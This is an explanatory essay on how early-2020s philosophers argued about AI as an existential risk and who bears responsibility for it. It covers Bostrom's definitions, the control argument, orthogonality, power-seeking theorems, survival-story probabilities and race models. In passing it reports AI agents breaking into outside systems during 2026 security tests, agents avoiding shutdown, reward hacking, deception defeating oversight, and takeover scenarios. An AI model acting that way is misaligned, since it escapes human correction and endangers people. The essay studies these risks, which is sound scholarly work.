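# AI as an existential risk in academic philosophy of the early 2020s, and who is held responsible for it

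## Existential risk, responsibility and the philosophers who wrote about them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In the early 2020s, academic philosophers debated whether artificial intelligence (AI) poses such a risk, how it might do so, and who would be responsible for addressing it.

The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines might one day hold supremacy over the world, and the computer scientist Alan Turing warned in 1951 that intelligent machines would eventually take control. For decades, most academics left the subject to film-makers. Vold and Harris recount in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (2021) that academic interest grew only in the 2010s, partly because of rapid progress in deep learning. They add that the films misled people about scholars' concerns, which have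 little to do with conscious machines that decide to destroy humanity.

### Scope, severity and permanence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its standard academic meaning. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) describes risks by their scope, meaning the size of the group at risk, and their intensity (which Bostrom later called severity), meaning how badly each member would fare. Existential risks are extreme on both scales because they threaten all or almost all future generations with death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. An asteroid like the one that struck the Earth 66 million years ago is perhaps the clearest example.

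A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide disaster that need not be permanent or threaten humanity's survival. Bostrom's examples include thinning of the ozone layer and a large pandemic. He classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years, as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover. By the same reasoning, a disaster that killed most people alive would not count as existential if the survivors rebuilt.

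Some scholars in the humanities object to this ranking. In *Endgame Philosophy*, Schuster and Woods (2021) point out that genocide can never count as an existential risk under Bostrom's scheme, because it destroys one people but not the species. Bostrom had written that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable. That answers a charge of indifference, but it doesn't quite answer the objection to which risks he ranks highest.

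Bostrom's third quantity was probability, by which he meant the best current subjective estimate. He held that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if it is fairly probable and if human action can make it much more or less likely.

Philosophers still disagree about what counts as an existential risk. Hardly any restrict the term to human extinction. Vold and Harris found only one author who does, although two of the works they cite call that definition the most common. Some writers include the collapse of global civilisation. Bostrom includes futures in which people survive but humanity's technological and moral potential is permanently and drastically reduced. Others include futures with suffering on an astronomical scale. Vold and Harris focus mostly on extinction because it is the least controversial case.

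In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) finds it not completely clear what the notion of existential catastrophe amounts to, and asks, among other things, whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. These definitions can classify the same case differently. If a society could still in principle reach a splendid future but has become very unlikely to do so, it has kept its potential but lost most of its expected value. This matters for AI because some of the feared outcomes are slow and partial, and whether they count as existential depends on the definition used.

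### How AI could bring a catastrophe about

Even a very large disaster may leave survivors. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) examine how a disaster could reach everyone, in three phases: it starts to do damage, grows to a global scale, and reaches the last survivors. Prevention could stop it in the first phase, response in the second, and resilience in the third. They also distinguish catastrophes that kill everyone directly from those that lead to extinction indirectly, by "removing our ability to continue flourishing over a longer period".

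A gamma-ray burst that struck the whole planet would cause extinction directly. Nuclear war, if it caused extinction at all, would more likely do so indirectly. Many people would survive the explosions, but ruined land and scarce resources might kill them over a number of years. Vold and Harris think AI could pose either kind of risk and judge the direct kind even less probable than the indirect. It is doubtful whether most human-made catastrophes would end in extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, concludes that nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage justify strong preventive effort as catastrophes, but that it remains unclear how plausible they are as causes of extinction.

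AI risks can also be sorted by what goes wrong. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) say that analysts tend to divide them into misuse risks and accident risks. Misuse risks come from people who use AI unethically, especially with malicious intent. Accident risks come from systems that behave in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think this division leaves out a great deal, and they add structural risks, which arise when a technology changes the environment and incentives under which people act.

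Their historical illustration is the European railway system before the First World War. One prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, is that interlocking timetables forced states into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation and helped cause a war that few had planned. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Their AI example concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's confidence that some of its weapons would survive a first strike. If AI made it much easier to track missile submarines, a state that feared for its own might escalate early in a crisis, for defensive reasons, and the resulting war need not involve any AI system.

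This scheme is useful for questions of responsibility because Zwetsloot and Dafoe say whom each perspective brings into view. The misuse perspective directs attention to a malicious individual's motives, incentives or access to the technology, and the accident perspective to an engineer who might have been more patient, competent or cautious. The structural perspective is based on the assumption that changing one person's conduct would often barely change the level of risk. They compare the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set the snow moving.

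The labels, however, carry implications about blame. In the discussion under a forum post called *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant noted that a catastrophe caused by negligence fits neither "accident" nor "misuse", since nobody intends it but somebody is still at fault. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that "accident" does suggest blame when a company deploys a product, as with Boeing and the crashes of its 737 MAX airliner, whereas "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation did wrong. Since people can disagree about whether the same word implies blame, it is safer to treat the three labels as claims about causes and to argue about fault separately.

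### Responsibility before and after the event

Forward-looking responsibility is an obligation to see to it that some future state of affairs comes about or is avoided. A landlord, for example, is responsible in this sense for having working smoke alarms in her block of flats. She can send an electrician to do the work, but she must make sure it gets done. Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable, and perhaps blameworthy, for something that has already happened. If a fire breaks out and the alarms stay silent, investigators will ask who let the batteries die and whether that person had an excuse.

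*Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation* (Hedlund, 2022) sets out different conditions for backward-looking and forward-looking responsibility. People are normally responsible in the backward-looking sense for what they have caused, provided they understood the moral nature of the act and did not act under coercion or in ignorance. Forward-looking responsibility also requires an agent who can make moral judgements and has some freedom to act, but the agent must be able to help bring about a future outcome. What the agent caused in the past may be irrelevant. For example, if a landlord sells a building in which none of the alarms work, the new owner has to get them fixed even though he didn't break them.

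Philosophers sometimes describe forward-looking responsibility as a relation with three parts: A owes it to B to see to it that X. For existential risk, B would be everyone alive and, on many views, the people who would otherwise live later. It is harder to say who A is. Many agents may have some capacity to affect the outcome, as Hedlund notes, so capacity alone doesn't identify A. In *The future of AI in our hands?*, Persson and Hedlund (2021) borrow principles from climate ethics to divide the obligation among companies, states and individuals.

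Persson and Hedlund argue that whether AI turns out well or badly depends largely on choices people make now and later, so asking what to do is more fruitful than speculating about where the technology is heading. They set aside the question of whom to blame, fire or fine when a machine goes wrong. Extinction gives a further reason to focus on what people should do in advance, though this is an inference from the definitions. Much ordinary safety regulation follows disasters, as when an inquiry into a building fire leads to a change in the fire code. After human extinction, nobody would be left to hold an inquiry or to be blamed, sued or compensated, so people can only meet their responsibility for preventing it beforehand.

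Blame is still relevant. Some existential catastrophes, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny, would leave survivors who could at least say who was at fault. Long before any catastrophe, people can also be held responsible for neglecting precautions. Hedlund reports an argument, which goes back to the political philosopher Robert Goodin, that a forward-looking obligation means something only if others can hold the agent to account for failing to meet it. Hedlund, however, holds that neither forward-looking nor backward-looking responsibility requires the other. But if Goodin is even partly right, accountability for existential risk can't wait for the outcome. It has to be based on things people can check while they are still around, such as whether a company skipped a safety test.

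### Oxford, Cambridge and the numbers

A few small research centres shaped the discussion for most of this period. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005, initially for three years, and brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed at Cambridge in 2012. The Oxford institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy. By the institute's account, their relationship deteriorated, and the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. In a statement quoted in the forum post *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, the university called the decision difficult and said the institute had made an important contribution.

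Much of the vocabulary above comes from this circle. Bostrom supplied the definition, Anders Sandberg of the same institute co-wrote the paper on how extinctions unfold, and Dafoe directed a centre there when the article on structural risk appeared. This shared origin helps explain why some critics of the institute start by attacking the terms, though it doesn't count against the distinctions themselves, which those critics can use as well as anyone.

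Toby Ord, another philosopher at the institute, published *The Precipice*, a book for general readers, in March 2020. Ord's best guess for the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years was one in six. The largest risk was unaligned AI, which Ord put at one in ten. Unaligned AI means AI whose goals and conduct do not fit what humans intend or value. Ord put the risk from pandemics at one in thirty, and from nuclear war and climate change at one in a thousand each.

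Ord based his one in ten estimate for AI on what he took to be the overall view of experts, that there is about a one in two chance of developing AI agents able to outperform humans at almost every task within the century. If nearly all of the risk comes from such agents, his estimate implies a chance of roughly one in five that things go permanently wrong once they exist (0.1 divided by 0.5). Both inputs are judgements. Ord asked readers not to treat the numbers as completely objective and said that they were meant to show the right order of magnitude. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes this warning and adds that people may still anchor too strongly on the figures.

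Vold and Harris decline to give probabilities. Existential catastrophes have no precedent, so the case for expecting one has to be theoretical, and standard risk analysis has little data to use. The one-in-ten estimate is therefore best read as a single careful writer's degree of belief.

Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that none of the estimates had moved far. For AI, he described both reassuring and worrying changes. The leading systems had become language models, which were not inherently agents and had absorbed a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong, so the remaining difficulty was "making them care". Governments had also started to take the danger seriously, but the largest companies on Earth had begun to race each other. Ord also expected that people would be able to build powerful agents out of language models. Developers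 have since done so, which makes the talk somewhat less reassuring.

The subject reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta. The philosophers David Chalmers, Daniel Dennett and Peter Singer also signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that, according to a short preamble, people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to make this easier.

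The statement's brevity helped to gather signatures, but the phrase "a global priority" didn't assign the work to anyone. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the press release that the AI industry and the world's governments both needed to confront the risk, but people could sign the statement even if they completely disagreed with that.

### Three framings

A framing describes what the risk is, how it comes about and when, and so suggests who could act on it. Sometimes a writer says who, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe do with their engineer and their malicious individual. Otherwise readers have to infer this, and they can get it wrong, because the power to stop a danger may lie somewhere other than where the danger arises. For example, a company may build a dangerous system that only a government can keep off the market.

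Three framings dominate the philosophical writing of these years. In the first, the danger is that humans build an AI system more capable than themselves and cannot control it, so the people who design such systems seem to be the ones who should act. In the second, the danger comes from competition between companies and states, deliberate misuse, and smaller harms that accumulate until societies can no longer recover, so no single designer could remove it. In the third, talk of extinction is part of the problem because it distracts from the harms AI does now and from the people and companies responsible for them.

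## The view that humans could lose control of a more capable AI

The control problem is how to keep human control over an AI system more capable than humans. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that if people give their purposes to a machine and cannot easily interfere with it, they had better be quite sure that they have given it the purpose they really want. Later writers developed the worry mostly through examples, and Vold and Harris found that hardly anyone had laid it out as an explicit argument. They did so in 2021, drawing on Bostrom, Chalmers, the philosopher John Danaher and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

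### The argument, premise by premise

In slightly simplified wording, with P for premises and C for conclusions, the argument runs:

- **P1.** People could build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over every other form of intelligence.
- **P2.** If a system had that advantage over humans, they might be unable to control it.
- **C1.** So people could build an AI system that they cannot control.
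- **P3.** A system's intelligence is logically independent of its goals.
- **C2.** So people could build an AI system that they cannot control and whose goals do not fit human values.
- **P4.** AI systems are likely to settle on certain subgoals that are bad for humans.
- **C3.** So people could build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence.

The traditional support for P1 is the idea of an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than they could. That machine could design a still better one, and so on up to a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. Bostrom thinks a less capable "seed AI" would be enough to start the process if it could improve its own architecture.

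An AI that could improve itself might never do so. Vold and Harris answer this with the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources. Greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, so a capable system would have a reason to seek it. Self-improvement may also have natural limits. Yoshua Bengio has speculated that all forms of intelligence run into a "wall of complexity", and Chalmers pointed out that an AI might lack the resources it needed for upgrades. Vold and Harris conclude that an intelligence explosion is neither inevitable nor impossible.

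One argument for P2 is an analogy with gorillas. Their fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves, because people are more intelligent. Russell calls the prospect of humans ending up in the same position the "gorilla problem". Capable systems can also be hard to understand. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it made some successful moves that its engineers had not foreseen and struggled to interpret.

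P3 is a form of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Russell imagines a machine asked to reverse ocean acidification. It finds a catalyst that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates. Several critics find it absurd that a machine clever enough to do this would be too stupid to see what was wrong with the plan. Defenders appeal to David Hume, who held that nobody can infer what ought to be from what is. If Hume was right, a system could learn every fact about how the world is without reaching any moral conclusion.

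Developers choose a system's first goals, and the task of choosing good ones is called alignment. Vold and Harris explain why it is hard. People disagree about values and are often confused about their own. They also state their wishes badly, as King Midas did when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. A robot vacuum cleaner that scores points for the dirt it collects may learn to dump the dirt and collect it again. Even a machine that copied human values perfectly would copy their faults, and it might hinder moral progress.

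The argument for P4 again relies on instrumental convergence. All computing and physical action takes space, matter and energy, so more of these would help with almost any goal. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the resources people need to live. It could do this without hating anyone. Stephen Hawking made the same point by comparing humanity to ants whose anthill is in the way of a hydroelectric scheme.

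### What follows from the premises

The conclusion is only that people could build such a system. Vold and Harris call this a "(very) low probability risk", and an indirect one, since in their scenarios people die as a side effect of what the AI does to their surroundings. But the argument doesn't support the "very low", because showing that something is possible doesn't establish how probable it is, and Vold and Harris had said that they would not assign a probability. The phrase is probably best read as their impression.

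The argument for C1 depends on what "decisive strategic advantage" means. Bostrom defined it as enough superiority to dominate the world completely. Vold and Harris use it more loosely, to mean ability well above the human level in some relevant domains. Bostrom's definition makes P2 almost self-evident, but it also makes P1 a very strong claim. P1 is much easier to accept on the looser definition, but P2 becomes doubtful, because a bank can switch off a program that trades shares better than its whole staff.

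C2 follows if "could" means only that logic doesn't rule it out. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. On the strong version, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal in every environment. On the weak version, each such pairing is possible in at least one environment. The weak version is enough to establish a bare possibility, but anyone who thinks the danger is likely also needs evidence about which goals real training methods produce.

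P4 is a stronger claim than the convergence thesis that supports it. Agents might all seek resources without harming people, or harm people without ending or permanently ruining humanity's prospects. Much of the recent criticism concerns this gap.

Some of what Vold and Harris assumed about AI is also out of date. In 2021 they could write that AI systems' abilities were limited to specific domains and that many scholars thought general systems were a long way off. They also cited Russell's view that people had been safe so far partly because most systems worked in virtual worlds or laboratories. By late 2026 a single model can write software, prove new theorems and summarise a court case, and companies run such models as agents with access to real computers. Vold and Harris mentioned that people might have incentives to improve AI even if a machine had no drive to improve itself. Improving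 AI is now a large industry, and AI writes most of the code at its leading companies. It is no longer reasonable to object that nobody has any idea how to start building general systems, though none of this proves P1.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis and agree that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. But they deny that the two claims can be combined, because each is true only in its own sense of "intelligence". A machine that escaped human control would need general intelligence, like a human's but greater, while the orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding good means to a given end. An argument that uses both claims as premises is invalid if "intelligence" changes meaning between them.

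Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises concern general intelligence, it is unclear why a machine with more of it than humans couldn't reflect on its goals and revise them, as humans do, sometimes for ethical reasons. If both concern instrumental intelligence, the machine may be no more dangerous than an ordinary chess program, which plays very well but never considers anything beyond the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that does become dangerous, but only after it has thought about its electricity supply and its own survival. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering which goals matter and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that a machine able to think that far beyond the game could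 also consider whether winning is worth it.

They illustrate this with a vastly improved AlphaGo. On the standard picture, it can work out that it will lose if someone turns it off, and even that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning. Yet it apparently can't have the thought that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find this line between the thoughts it can and can't have arbitrary.

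Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that there is no line between instrumental and general intelligence, since the AI could have the ethical thoughts too. He also couldn't find any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he would treat all of it as instrumental. The language models of 2026 support his first point, because they discuss promises, rights and suffering quite competently. It is still disputed whether such thoughts would change what a system pursues.

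Müller and Cannon had considered this possibility, that an AI might see what is right but lack the motivation to do it. They answer that anyone defending it would have to argue for it, and would then no longer need the orthogonality thesis. It is fair to ask for an argument, but to show that this is possible, it is enough that an agent could understand moral reasons without being moved by them, and some people are like this. Their objection is stronger against the claim that an AI would probably be indifferent to ethics. They conclude that they could be wrong, that the stakes justify more work, and that instrumental AI could do very significant damage without any superintelligence.

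A more recent objection, made in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), is that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve an organism's needs, so evolved intelligence always comes with values and the paperclip scenario is highly unrealistic. The link between intelligence and values is plausible for animals, but AI systems are produced by a different process. A built-in concern for its own survival would also be undesirable in a machine.

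### The intelligence explosion

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, attacks the singularity hypothesis, the traditional support for P1. The hypothesis is that self-improving AI agents will soon become many times more intelligent than ordinary humans. Thorstad argues that it relies on insufficiently supported assumptions about growth, and that the leading philosophical defences, by Chalmers and Bostrom, do not overcome the case for scepticism.

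The outcome depends heavily on those assumptions. If every round of self-improvement adds 10 per cent to a system's ability, fifty rounds make it more than a hundred times as able. If the first round adds 10 per cent and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 22 per cent. Each version is better at research than the last in both cases, so Good's argument gives a reason to expect improvement to continue but doesn't establish which pattern it will follow. AI now does a growing share of AI research, so the loop has begun, with people still in it, but this doesn't settle how fast the returns will shrink.

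If Thorstad is right, the danger may come more slowly, giving people longer to notice their mistakes, but there could still be danger. Millions of AI systems of roughly human ability, in charge of much of the economy and of weapons, could perhaps overpower humanity by their numbers. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial intelligence*, review two influential arguments for catastrophic risk. The first relies on the singularity hypothesis. The second holds that capable AI systems will seek power, and it doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Kirk-Giannini reviewed the challenges to the power-seeking argument in a talk at the *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk*, held by MINT, a research group in the philosophy of AI, and concluded that there is "still cause for serious concern".

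### Whether capable AI would seek power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often run together:

- **Goal realization:** some things, such as power, would help a wide range of agents to achieve their goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power.

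Thorstad thinks that only the last of these is enough to support a prediction of existential catastrophe, and that defenders usually argue for the first. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The question is whether AI systems would have similar restraints.

Defenders reply that training often produces the wrong goals. In one example, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Thorstad agrees that such errors will occur, but a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned without endangering anyone. He thinks that no error so far has been nearly large enough to cause a catastrophe, and that many of the examples involve very simple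 systems. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons.

This is some evidence that language models understand instructions better than the machines in the older thought experiments do, but it is weaker evidence about how they act. A model can give the right answer in conversation and still overstep its limits when it has a task and the tools to carry it out. In 2026, several companies' agents broke into real outside systems during security tests. These break-ins were far less serious than an attempt to disempower humanity, but they show that moral understanding alone does not keep an agent within its limits.

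Other researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is the normal case. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. It chooses the course with the highest total reward, counting later rewards for less. They defined the power of a state *s* as:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V\*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent could achieve from *s*. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because power concerns the future. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is roughly how well an agent can be expected to do from a given position when its goals are not yet known.

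In "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that a state with more options has at least as much power under most ways of assigning rewards. Suppose an agent can settle in any of nine states, one of which is being switched off. If nine different rewards are assigned to the states at random, being switched off gets the highest reward only one time in nine. An agent that seeks the highest reward would therefore usually avoid being switched off.

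Thorstad doubts that much about real agents follows from this theorem, because developers do not assign rewards at random. A person who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her across, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most of these options are bad, but it doesn't follow that a decently brought-up person could easily have come to prefer a bad one. Thorstad also imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large, inescapable network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. By the same theorem, most agents would then tend to go to Dreamland. So either the danger is easy to fix, or counting options is a poor way to predict what sophisticated agents will do.

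In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). For several precise definitions of "larger", he proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is at least as likely to choose more power as less. But it is often impossible to say which of two options gives more power.

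In a four-outcome version of Tarsney's own example, nobody can predict an agent's choice from the idea that agents seek power without knowing the agent's goals. One option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving the other three with a one-third chance each. The other lets it raise one outcome's chance to a half, leaving the other three with a one-sixth chance each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with any of the others does better with the first option, because it can rule out the one it dreads. An agent that wants only one outcome does better with the second, which gives that outcome a chance of a half instead of a third.

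An important exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, which is at least as good as any alternative for every agent that maximises expected utility. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is much more useful for predicting AI systems that have a good chance of such power than for predicting systems that live among many rivals, where seeking power requires sacrifices and is risky. P1 therefore matters a good deal after all. If one system could gain an overwhelming advantage, Thorstad's comparison with a bank robber is less reassuring, though the system might still have values that held it back. The case for a single AI takeover is weaker if many systems of similar strength keep one another in check.

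### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), put the burden of proof on optimists. Their argument has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Destruction here means extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must reject one of the premises and should be able to say how it will fail. They consider a period of a few thousand years and describe four ways humanity could survive it.

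In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to pose an existential risk. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this will happen, because companies devote so much money and talent to AI and more computing power has steadily improved it. They add that systems of roughly human ability might also pose such a risk if there were a great many of them.

In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research that would make AI much more powerful. Governments would first have to agree that the danger was real, and then give up the rewards of continuing the research even as their rivals continued it. The ban would also have to last. Cappelen and colleagues think serious accidents are among the more likely causes of such a ban.

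In the alignment survival story, humanity survives because powerful AI systems have no interest in destroying it, even if they don't love it. They might, perhaps, care only about abstruse mathematics. Such systems would still compete with people for energy and computing resources, and people's attempts to control them could give them a reason to fight back. If they left humanity alone, companies would build other, more useful systems.

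In the oversight story, some powerful systems have dangerous goals, but people reliably detect these systems and switch them off. This is difficult to sustain over time, because even an annual risk of one in a thousand gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster over a thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues also expect dangerous abilities to sometimes advance faster than safety methods, even if AI helps to develop those methods.

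### Multiplying the chances

To estimate the chance of destruction, Cappelen and colleagues ask how likely each of the four safeguards is to fail if the ones before it have failed, and multiply the answers. They compare this to slices of Swiss cheese, where a disaster gets through only if there is a hole in every slice. One of their imaginary forecasters, whom they call an alignment fan, puts most hope in alignment:

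| Way to survive | Chance that it works if the earlier ones fail | Chance that it fails | Chance that all have failed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Cultural plateau | 20% | 80% | 72% |
| Alignment | 50% | 50% | 36% |
| Oversight | 40% | 60% | 21.6% |

This forecaster should think that AI has a 21.6 per cent chance of destroying humanity. Someone who gives every safeguard a 50 per cent chance of working should put the risk at 6.25 per cent. A pessimist who gives each 10 per cent should put it at about 66 per cent, and an optimist who gives each 90 per cent should put it at one in ten thousand. Cappelen and colleagues say that the optimist rates humanity's chance of survival 6,561 times higher than the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between their chances of destruction. Their chances of survival, 99.99 and about 34 per cent, differ by a factor of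 about three.

Cappelen and colleagues think the most optimistic figures are unreasonable and conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5 per cent. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 per cent chance can keep the total risk below 5 per cent only by believing that alignment or oversight would save humanity at least three times out of four if very powerful systems did appear. This calculation is a useful check on casual confidence, but its result is no more reliable than the guesses used to produce it.

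The multiplication is mathematically sound. The chance that several things all happen equals the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. The safeguards need not be independent, as long as each later probability is estimated as if the earlier safeguards had failed. People find this hard to do. Suppose someone considers alignment and oversight separately and gives each a 50 per cent chance of failing. If the two are unrelated, both fail a quarter of the time. But if alignment fails because the systems have learned to deceive their makers, oversight is likely to fail as well. If the chance of that is 90 per cent, both fail 45 per cent of the time. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the problems for alignment and oversight overlap. A forecaster who overlooks this will underestimate the danger, though overlooking a fifth way to survive would have the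 opposite effect.

Another assumption in the model is that one successful safeguard is enough. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, challenges this in a reply called *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. If the risk builds up because institutions come to depend on many connected AI systems, a technical plateau may not remove it, since existing systems could go on making societies more fragile. Suppose the forecaster who gives every safeguard a 50 per cent chance of success also gives this slower kind of catastrophe a 4 per cent chance even after a technical plateau. That adds 2 percentage points (half of 4), raising the total risk from 6.25 to 8.25 per cent. Vredenburgh would also count a future in which people survive with terribly low wellbeing as an existential catastrophe.

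### Who would have to act

Vold and Harris report that many people think the best way to reduce the risk is to align AI systems when they are first built, and refer readers to research on AI safety and machine ethics. This suggests that the people who design and train the systems are responsible, though that is an inference. Cappelen and colleagues link each survival story to what people should do, but they mostly address humanity as a whole. The reader usually has to work out who in particular should act.

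If AI progress stalls permanently, Cappelen and colleagues think that little need be done to prevent extinction, and safety researchers can turn to lesser harms such as misinformation. Vredenburgh's objection applies here too, because somebody would still have to monitor how fragile societies were becoming, much as central banks run stress tests on the financial system. If survival depends on alignment, the main task falls to developers. Lawmakers may also have a role, because Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI systems with rights might be more willing to live in peace with people. If it depends on oversight, somebody must pay for the tools that detect and disable dangerous systems, and fallible people must operate them.

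A ban is a task for governments, and by 2026 campaigners were demanding one. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents make a ban more likely, and they draw the uncomfortable conclusion that preventing an accident could leave humanity in more danger. In their example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed enough to halt research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They do not infer that people should let accidents happen whenever they can, but they want safety researchers to work on turning accidents into bans. They also see a reason to make companies pay for harm afterwards instead of requiring a licence beforehand, and they would hold the whole industry responsible for an accident, not just a few bad actors.

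Vredenburgh agrees that accidents are a more promising route to a ban than calm reflection. Each new system adds only a little risk, so a government that judges systems one at a time may never find a reason to stop, even if the total risk is alarming. But she doubts that it is morally permissible for officials to act on this. A regulator who keeps safety rules loose in the hope of a useful accident seems to treat the accident's victims as a mere means. A regulator who keeps them loose only for economic growth may not be doing that, but is then relying on luck for an accident bad enough to cause a ban but not so bad that it threatens humanity's survival.

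Because the chances are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the total, provided that the others stay the same. If developers halved the alignment fan's 50 per cent chance that alignment fails, the total would fall from 21.6 to 10.8 per cent. It would fall by the same amount if governments halved the 80 per cent chance that a ban fails. Which of these groups should do more therefore depends on what each can change, and on how much that would burden everyone else.

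## The view that the danger lies in races, misuse and accumulated damage

The control argument depends on an AI system escaping human control. Races, misuse and accumulated damage could contribute to an existential catastrophe even if no system escapes, and they depend less on an AI's goals than on what companies, governments and users do.

Races overlap with the control problem, because competitors may be racing towards a system that nobody can control. But a race could lead to disaster even if developers know how to build a system safely, because they might not do so for fear that a rival will finish first.

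### A model of a race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this worry into a small mathematical model. *n* teams compete to build the first AI, which is assumed to be very powerful. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

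Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and that all have chosen the same level of safety. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely, at a cost of ε/*n*. The team has no reason to cut further once the gain and the cost are equal, which happens when:

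*s* = μ / (*en*)

This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If μ is at least as large as *en*, every team chooses total safety. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more about one another. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
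|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
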